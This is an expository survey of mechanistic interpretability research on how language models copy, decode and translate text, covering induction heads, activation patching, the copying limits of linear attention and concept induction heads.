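# How language models copy, edit, decode and translate text

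## Tokens, attention heads and the ways of testing what they do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it, the weights, until it predicts well how existing texts go on, and since a text may contain a request, the continuation may be an answer. Some of the plainest requests ask for a given piece of text back, either unchanged or in another form. With the sentence "The cat sleeps." a user can set a model five such tasks:

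| Request | Text in the prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | The cat sleeps. | The cat sleeps. |
| Put it in capitals | The cat sleeps. | THE CAT SLEEPS. |
| Decode it from base64 | VGhlIGNhdCBzbGVlcHMu | The cat sleeps. |
| Decode it from rot13 | Gur png fyrrcf. | The cat sleeps. |
| Translate it into French | The cat sleeps. | Le chat dort. |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data in printable characters, and rot13 is a cipher that replaces every letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. In each row, the output depends on the input part by part. For example, *dort* comes from "sleeps", and the "t" of "cat" comes from the "g" of "png". Researchers can therefore trace an error to a specific part of the input, unlike an error in a model's essay, which makes these tasks convenient for studying what happens inside a model.

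The tasks differ in what the model must preserve. Repeating a text requires preserving every token, the unit in which the model reads and writes. Converting a text to capitals preserves the letters but usually changes the tokens. Decoding requires recovering letters that may not appear in the encoded string, and translation preserves the meaning but not the letters.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the vocabularies of models recorded for October and November 2026 range from about 115,000 to about 248,000 entries. Tokenizers also differ in where they split text, and the splits are not always where a reader would expect. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four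 tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

Byte-pair encoding is a common way to draw up the list of tokens. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text. The order of the merges then determines how a new string breaks up. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives the example of "abcd" after a space. The string splits into "a" and "bcd" if the rule that joins b and c ranks above the rule that joins c and d, and into "ab" and "cd" if the two ranks are swapped.

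Each token has a number, which selects a row of learned values called the token's embedding. The model works on this embedding and is not given the token's spelling. "cat" and "CAT" are two different entries in the vocabulary. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned which letters those three tokens contain.

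Models do learn some information about which letters their tokens contain. Sato and Sasano trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal numbers, to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the probe was right 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the information comes from the tokenizer. When they trained a small model on text with every letter replaced at random, the probe still reached 58.2 percent, because the tokenizer's merge rules influence which tokens can follow which.

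To spell a token, a model needs to know which letter is at each position, not just which letters the token contains. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to identify the letter at each position from a token's embedding. For three of the four models they tested, the probes identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time, but later letters progressively less often. Yet LLaMA3-8B, one of the three, spelled 94.41 percent of tokens correctly when prompted. Amber-6.7B, the weakest of the four, managed 58.86 percent. The rest of the spelling must come from somewhere other than the embedding.

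### Layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) first tested on translation. A transformer holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each hidden state.

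A layer revises a hidden state by adding to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the state at the last token position after layer *l* is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the state that arrives from the previous layer, mₗ is the output of a feed-forward network, aₗⱼ is the output of the layer's *j*-th attention head, and Σⱼ sums over all the heads in the layer. The feed-forward network works at one position at a time, and only attention heads bring in information from other positions. If *dort* depends on "sleeps", then one head, or several in succession, must have carried information from the position of "sleeps" to the position where the model predicts the French verb. Because the contributions are added together, what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. *A Mathematical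 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls the running sum a communication channel.

Hiraoka and Inui applied their probes at each layer to the hidden state from which the model was about to write the next letter. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy jumped shortly before the halfway point, and in the higher layers the probes identified the letters in every position almost perfectly. The model seems to assemble a word's spelling across its layers when the task requires it.

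After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again to get the next one. Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. When a model produces *dort*, it can therefore use the English sentence and the words "Le chat", which it has just written.

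Researchers can also apply the final matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues show an example with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the layer 20 state at "Tower" is closest to the token "France", with "Paris" third. They warn that this shows what information a state contains, but not whether the model uses it. The warning also applies to probes.

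### Where a head reads and what it carries

An attention head performs two operations. It computes which positions to read from, and it computes what to carry over from them.

For the first operation the head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a learned matrix, which gives a query, and multiplies the hidden state at every available position by another, which gives a key for each. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. For the second operation a third matrix produces a value at each position. The head mixes the values according to the weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, puts the mixture into the form in which it joins the current hidden state. Vaswani and colleagues wrote everything up to the mixing as

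Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. Softmax replaces each score *z* in a row by eᶻ divided by the sum of all the eᶻ in that row, which yields positive weights that add up to 1. Before this step, the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weight is zero. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is how many numbers a key has, helps training. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently with variance 1, their dot products have variance dₖ, so a large dₖ can produce very large scores, which push softmax into a range where the learning signal almost vanishes.

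A made-up example with three tokens shows the arithmetic. The current token is "sleeps", dₖ is 4, and the query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| sleeps | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

The mixture is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 1) + 0.245 × (1, 1) = (0.335, 0.910), which is closest to the value of "cat". If only the query changes, to (0, 2, 0, 2), the weights of "The" and "cat" trade places and the mixture becomes (0.910, 0.335). If only the values change, the head gives each token the same weight as before but produces a different mixture.

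Elhage and colleagues based their analysis of small transformers on the separation between where a head reads and what it carries over. This separation matters for any comparison of the five tasks, because two heads may both read from "cat" while one carries over the token and the other carries over something nearer to its meaning. A picture of where the heads read would not show this difference.

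Not every layer of a recent model works this way. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights released in November 2026, has 93 layers. Of these, 69 use a different mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention, and in the other 24 each position reads from at most 2,048 selected tokens. Todd and colleagues studied models such as GPT-J and Llama 2, which use standard attention in every layer. It is unclear how far findings about single heads apply to newer models that mix mechanisms.

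### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a model's output depends on a head, researchers interfere with the model while it runs, because even a complete record of what the head reads and writes would not show this.

A blunter test is ablation, which switches a component off by overwriting its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to see what fails. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Without induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, small models lost much of their ability to predict better as a text went on. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational. A failure after ablation shows that the model needed the component under those conditions, but a success does not show that the component normally does nothing,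 since other components may have compensated for its loss. A failure may also have little to do with the task, because zeros can put a model into a state that no ordinary text produces.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the outputs of its components. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved output from the Louvre run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved output carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information.

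What the map shows depends on the second prompt. If the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre prompt, the landmark stays the same while the language changes, so patching picks out the places where the model registers the language. This control is well suited to studying tasks that change a text's form but keep its content.

A successful patch shows that the inserted output is enough to shift the answer between the two prompts, but it does not show that the model needs that component or has no other route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that infer the second claim from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paying attention to the direction of the swap. Inserting outputs from a working run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary.

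Redundancy among heads complicates both methods. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary" with the help of heads that copy the name, and if one of them is ablated, a backup head copies it instead. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) report in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, on the same task, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name less than ablating only the 26 heads previously identified as performing the task. A head's measured effect therefore depends on what the other heads are doing. They also ranked heads by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. The correlation was as low as 0.15 on this task in GPT-2 medium, but reached 0.996 on a task whose paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

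Prompts that differ in only one respect give more dependable results, and one kind of intervention is rarely enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard: patching a component should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and the effect should hold on examples that were not used to find it.

### Few-shot prompts

Comparing tasks in this way requires prompts that pose different tasks in the same layout, such as few-shot prompts. Brown and colleagues used the term for a prompt that contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, with no change to the model's weights. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. A few-shot prompt for capitalizing words might be "dog : DOG, bird : BIRD, cat :", and one for translating into French might be "dog : chien,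 bird : oiseau, cat :". Neither prompt states the task, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

Todd and colleagues patched heads on prompts of this sort. They assembled more than 40 tasks, among them capitalizing the first letter of a word and translating English words into French, and averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer followed any rule, and ran the model on the spoiled prompts with one head's output replaced by its saved average. The effect of a head is the difference

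P(correct answer | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | spoiled prompt)

where P is the probability that the model assigns. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of 28 layers. The ten with the largest average effect sat mostly in its early and middle layers. For each task Todd and colleagues added up these ten heads' average outputs and inserted the sum into the model's hidden state on prompts with no examples at all. Average accuracy on six tasks, capitalizing and French included, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only words that the model got right when it had ten examples.

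The inserted sum differed from task to task, but the same ten heads supplied it for capitals and for French. Some of this agreement follows from the method, since Todd and colleagues selected heads by their average over all tasks and would have passed over a head that served only one. Still, it suggests that the model uses shared parts to recognise which task the examples call for. It leaves open whether the model also uses shared parts to carry out the task. Does it fetch "cat" with the same heads whether the output is to be "cat", "CAT" or *chat*, and do those heads play any part when the word arrives as "png"? Does the hidden state meanwhile contain the token, its letters, or a meaning from which the model could write any of these forms?

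## Repeating a random sequence exactly

A model can repeat "The cat sleeps." without copying all of it. Anyone who knows English could reasonably guess "sleeps" after "The cat", so part of a correct answer may come from what the model learned in training. Random tokens rule this out. Suppose a program draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats the sequence. On the first pass, no method has better than a 1 in 50,000 chance of predicting the next token. On the second pass, every token is predictable, but only from its earlier occurrence.

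Researchers usually express the difference as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token, and perfect copying gives a loss of 0. Olsson and colleagues also prefer random tokens for studying single heads. In ordinary text, a head may attend to an earlier word merely because that word would fit well next, which is easy to mistake for copying.

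### The induction circuit

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers continue a repeated sequence. In models with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward networks, they found second-layer heads that could do this even with random tokens, and named them induction heads. These heads are also called token induction heads to distinguish them from concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning.

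The pattern is [A][B] … [A], to be continued with [B]. Take the sequence "lamp seven frog … lamp", where A is "lamp" and B is "seven". Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head reads at every position from the position just before it. At "seven" it adds information about "lamp" to the hidden state, which now holds both the token itself and the token that preceded it.
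2. At the second "lamp", the induction head in the next layer computes a query from "lamp". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key that matches is the one at "seven".
3. The value at "seven" comes from that position's own token. The head's output matrix converts it into a higher logit for "seven".

Once the model has written "seven", the same steps run again with "seven" as A, and the induction head promotes "frog". Two heads can repeat a sequence this way whatever tokens it contains, because the steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are.

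One layer is not enough, because before any head has run, the hidden state at "seven" contains no trace of "lamp". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

kⱼ → σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the normal architecture, one-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from a longer text. With blended keys, they did gain from it, and deeper models began to gain from it earlier in training. One-layer models had therefore been limited by their lack of access to the preceding token.

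### Recognising an induction head

The weights of large models are hard to interpret, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

If a sequence of *s* tokens occurs twice, position *s* + *i* holds the same token as position *i*, and an ideal induction head at position *s* + *i* attends entirely to position *i* + 1. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention weight on that target, from 0 to 1. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 21 that scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on their measure of copying. Scores vary continuously across heads, so the number of heads counted as induction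 heads depends on the threshold a researcher chooses, and counts from papers with different thresholds are not comparable.

Elhage and colleagues found a way to detect copying from the weights alone. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices and the final matrix gives a table M, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much attending to token *j* raises the logit of token *i*. An eigenvector v of M is a combination of tokens that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. A positive λ means that the combination raises its own logits. This is copying in a loose sense, which includes a head that responds to "cat" by promoting both "cat" and "Cat".

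Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) describes a head that raises the logit of the token it attends to by 2 and that of the other token by 1. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive. The table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) describes a head that promotes only the other token, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) score a head by dividing the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The first table scores 4/4 = 1 and the second 0/2 = 0. A random table also scores near 0, because its positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common.

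In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, both in this table and in the corresponding one for matching queries with keys. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence that a head copies on average, but they do not prove that it copies every token. For example, the table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to its second token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

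### How copying develops in training

Induction heads form suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers and found that, in those with more than one layer, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The models' use of context changed in the same period. Before it, the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. Afterwards, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats. The changes in individual predictions suggest copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", a repeated name. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

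Lv and colleagues found that reliable copying can come much later. They trained models of 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 random sequences, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to supply the remaining six. The training loss settled after 5 billion tokens, but test accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged only at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise to new examples long after it has fitted its training set. Two other results fit this comparison. Models trained with different batch sizes learned to copy after about the same number of updates, around 38,000, even though they had processed very different amounts of text by then. With dropout, a regularisation method that also speeds up grokking, the surge came earlier, at 10 billion tokens.

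The analogy with grokking is loose, because a network that groks has typically memorised a small training set, whereas these models were trained on a large corpus and tested on a task that hardly occurs in it. Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, since an answer counts only if all six tokens are right. If a model gets each token right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 12 percent of the sequences, and at 95 percent it completes 74 percent. A steady improvement per token would therefore look like a jump. Lv and colleagues' result does show that the training loss is a poor guide to whether a model can copy.

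### Training without a reward for copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their prompts, including tasks set by few-shot examples. If so, a model that never learned to copy should be bad at such tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by training such a model with a method they called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

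Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, called HAPAX, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" had occurred before, the second occurrence stayed in the model's input, but predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" did not affect the weights. This removed 31.7 percent of tokens from the loss. To test copying, they presented 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and had the models predict the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version also counted similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, as matches, and its accuracy was 89 percent lower.

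Tasks whose answer stands in the prompt suffered as expected. Many tasks that require a new answer survived, and some improved. These are the accuracies, in percent, on prompts with five examples:

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Capitalize first letter | 38.5 | 68.6 |
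| Capitalize full word | 79.1 | 62.2 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Topic of a news item | 34.5 | 7.4 |

The large losses on sentiment and news topics occur because these tasks have only a few possible labels, so the right one often appears among the examples, where a model that copies can pick it up. In a revised version, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026), Sahin, Feucht and colleagues therefore removed all examples that shared the target answer. The HAPAX model then did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 13 of 22 before. The tasks tested included word-by-word translation. Both concept induction heads and function vector heads still formed.

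The experiment stops rewarding copying and also discourages it, because at the positions that still count in training, a token that has already followed the current one is by design never the right answer. Consistent with this, Sahin and colleagues found that only one of the model's 128 heads ever exceeded 80 percent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the experimental model's ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token to be copied. The drop of 66 percent therefore combines a weaker ability to copy with a learned tendency to avoid it. At least in models of this size, changing a word's form or recalling a capital does not depend on first becoming good at verbatim copying.

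The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed did not occur in the HAPAX model. When Sahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model improved gradually as well. The jump seems to occur because the model learns to copy, which helps with a large share of ordinary text, so we can infer little from it about other uses of a prompt.

### Copying outside the attention heads

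A model can also copy with very few induction heads if it has another component for the purpose. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added one to the end of the network. This component, the copy-paste head, distributes probability over the earlier positions in the text, and each position passes its share to the token that stands there. The model's prediction for a token *v* mixes the result with the usual probability over the vocabulary:

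p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

The model computes a new λ at each step, so it can rely on copying only where that helps. It learns where to copy through ordinary next-token prediction, without labels for those places.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this copy-paste component and gave them random sequences to repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. On 128-token prompts, each containing a 64-token sequence twice, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. But the copy-paste models with full attention predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. The number of induction heads therefore doesn't show how well a model copies. The new component does much of the copying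 that induction heads do in ordinary models, and it presumably still relies on the layers below to record which token preceded each position.

Godey and Artzi argue that an ordinary transformer needs the copy-paste head because its final matrix loses much of the error signal during training. This signal has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the matrix compresses it to the much smaller size of a hidden state. In their models with 135 million parameters, this step lost more than 99 percent of the signal, measured by its length as a vector. The copy-paste head's signal has only one number for each position in the text and loses less. Two controls support this explanation. When Godey and Artzi stopped the head's signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of just 257, gained nothing from the head.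 So copying is difficult partly because the model has to convert a correctly located token into output.

### The memory that copying needs

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Other architectures avoid this cost. State space models such as Mamba, and a family of methods called linear attention, merge each new token into a state of fixed size and keep nothing else. In its simplest form, linear attention updates a table S by

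Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the new token and kₜvₜᵀ is the table of all products of their entries. Multiplying S by a query returns a mixture of the stored values. Each step costs the same however long the text is, but there is a limit to what such a model can copy.

The limit follows from counting. There are Vⁿ different sequences of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of V. A state of *b* bits can take 2ᵇ different values. Once the model has read the sequence, everything it writes depends on the state, so two sequences that lead to the same state produce the same output, and at least one of the outputs is wrong. The model can therefore reproduce at most 2ᵇ of the Vⁿ sequences. To reproduce all of them it needs 2ᵇ ≥ Vⁿ, or

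b ≥ n · log₂ V

For a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens, log₂ V is about 16.6, so a sequence of 10,000 tokens needs about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Exact copying fails abruptly below this threshold. With ten bits too few, the model repeats fewer than one random sequence in a thousand without error.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved this limit for every model with a fixed-size state, and also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random sequences. The transformer construction resembles an induction head that matches the last *n* tokens instead of only the last one, and it fails only if the sequence contains the same run of *n* tokens twice. For a random sequence of length L drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Vⁿ. With L = 10,000 and V = 100,000, this bound is 1 in 100 for runs of two tokens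 and 1 in 10 million for runs of three.

The limit applies to random sequences; ordinary text is more regular and takes fewer bits. Even 21 kilobytes is not much for a modern model. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, models with a fixed-size state fail long before they run out of room. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers a passage of web text twice and asked for a third copy. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, clearly beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, although the larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold the text. When the researchers shuffled the words, both kinds of model did worse, and the largest Mamba model copied no string of 300 tokens correctly.

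Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, distinguish what linear attention models can store from what they learn to store. They trained small models to memorise random pairs of tokens and return the second when given the first. The number of pairs a model could recall was proportional to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192. This is far from the theoretical optimum, because each answer was one of 4,096 tokens and so carried only 12 bits. Even so, a single layer of the size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs spread over a text of 16,000 tokens.

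After ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto's language model with standard attention could copy from its context, but a comparable one with linear attention could not do so reliably. After fine-tuning on copying, the linear-attention model reproduced long passages accurately. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspect that ordinary text offers too little practice. Only 1.7 percent of its tokens complete a rare pair that has occurred earlier in the same context. The HAPAX experiment's figure of 31.7 percent is higher because it includes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can often predict without looking back. They then did roughly the opposite of HAPAX by repeating sentences within the text during the last fifth of training and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. This closed the gap to standard attention in predicting rare pairs that recur after a long distance,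 but made general prediction slightly worse.

### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine the two designs, using a fixed-size state in most layers and standard attention in a few. Qwen3.5, a family of open models from China, has three linear-attention layers for each standard one, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models have four standard layers out of 40. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and attributes most of the long-range recall in such models to their standard attention layers.

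The linear-attention layers in hybrid models also contribute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested hybrid models on a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood", asking for the value of one key. Each step of copying a sequence is a lookup of this kind. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19, a standard attention layer, was the first to retrieve the answer. Zeng and colleagues then took the output of the linear-attention layers just before layer 19 from a prompt about another key and inserted it at the last position. The model gave the other key's value in 99 percent of cases, so the linear layers had prepared the query and standard attention carried out the lookup.

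Ablation alone would have missed this, because the model still answered every question correctly with the same linear layers switched off. Layer 19 hardly attended to the right entry any more, but later attention layers made up for the loss. Removing the model's first linear layer, however, reduced accuracy to 5 percent. Its block appears to preserve which token was at each position.

This division of labour has a mathematical counterpart. In a task called selective copying, the input contains numbers that give the distance back to the token to be copied. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer can solve this task with little memory. The Mamba layer keeps the most recent number in its state, and the attention layer uses that number to fetch the token.

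### Where exact copying fails

Length remains a problem even when the model can attend to the whole text. Godey and Artzi gave their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention a random sequence of 1,024 tokens twice, well within the length it had been trained on. Its loss on the second half was 13.8 nats, higher than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess. A typical correct token received about a twentieth of the probability it would have had under a uniform guess, so the model was confidently predicting wrong tokens. Much larger models may handle this length easily.

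Near-repeats cause errors for a different reason. Suppose a text contains "lamp seven frog" in one place and "lamp seven door" in another. After "lamp seven", a head that matches only one or two tokens has no basis for choosing between "frog" and "door". Long random sequences contain many such repeats by chance. Among 10,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, about 500 pairs of positions hold the same token, so a model must match more than one token to copy the sequence without error. To measure how far back one of their transformers matched, Jelassi and colleagues trained it to copy random strings of letters, then tested it on strings that contained the same run of letters twice. Runs of up to four letters did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at five. The model apparently used the last five letters or so to keep its place. Source code, legal forms and successive drafts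 of a document contain much longer identical passages, and there a model has to keep its place by other means.

Models can also fail to repeat tokens that hardly occur in training. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, sometimes using different text, so a string can receive its own token and then almost never appear in the training data. The model then has little chance to learn the token's embedding or how to produce it. An induction head may attend to the right position and still not raise the right logit. In the best-known case, which came to light in early 2023, GPT-3 models could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name that had its own token, and wrote unrelated words such as "distribute" instead.

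Rarity may not be the whole cause of such failures. Godey and Artzi trained models on sequences of a single repeated symbol, with vocabularies of up to 512,000 symbols. At the largest size, where each symbol is rare, an ordinary model reached only 34 percent accuracy, though this is about the easiest copying task there is. The model with a copy-paste head, which could point to the symbol in the text instead of producing it through the final matrix, solved the task at every size.

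## Copying a word by its meaning

An induction head attends to one earlier token and raises the logit of that same token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that this mechanism cannot handle, translating the French for "potatoes" into English. A tokenizer may split the French, which the paper writes as "pommes des terre", into the four tokens "p", "ommes", "des" and "terre", and the English into two, "pot" and "atoes". Neither English token occurs in the French, and no single French token corresponds to "atoes", so the model must at some point treat the four French tokens as a unit.

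Olsson and colleagues found an early hint that induction heads can do more than repeat tokens. They gave their 40-layer model a sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, a head in layer 7 attended to the words in an earlier version that corresponded to what came next. Its attention moved through the earlier sentence roughly in order, deviating where the languages differed in word order or token count.

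The same head also matched repeated random tokens. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head in layer 21. It was good at finding the right place, but its output did much less to promote the exact token there. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process this output further. They suggested that the head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and translate when it reads the output of earlier layers, if those layers represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly. They called the example anecdotal, and one head on one prompt can't show how models usually translate.

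### Finding heads that carry whole words

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads. Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time helps the model predict "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

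The prompt consists of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line with the same random tokens and "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so "waxwing" no longer occurs in full. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save the head's output at the last random token before the second "w".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and insert the saved output at the same position.
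3. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises at the next position, where the model has just read "w".

The concept copying score of head *h* in layer *l* is the average rise over many words:

ConceptCopying(l, h) = mean over words c of [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

Here c₂ is the word's second token. The experimenters change the head only at the position before "w", so any effect on "ax" must come from information that the head wrote there and later layers used.

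The token copying score uses spans of random tokens r instead of words and measures the first token of the span:

TokenCopying(l, h) = mean over spans r of [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names and other subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, as their test words. They tested four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The first three were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens each, and Pythia on only 0.3 trillion.

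The two scores picked out largely different heads. Across all heads, they were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The best concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while the best token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. A head might score well on concept copying by carrying a list of upcoming tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on the second token of a random span. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

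Single heads have very small effects, however. In Llama-2-7b, the best concept head, in layer 14, scores 0.0011, so inserting its output raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The next head scores about a tenth of that. Restoring one head while everything else remains corrupted may well do little, but the ranking below the top head depends on tiny differences. The experiments that remove or replace many heads together are better evidence.

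### Where the two kinds of head attend

When "waxwing" is split into several tokens, starting with "w" and ending with "wing", only the hidden state at "wing" can represent the whole word, because the model has not yet processed the full word at any earlier token. An attention head that copies whole words should therefore attend to their last token.

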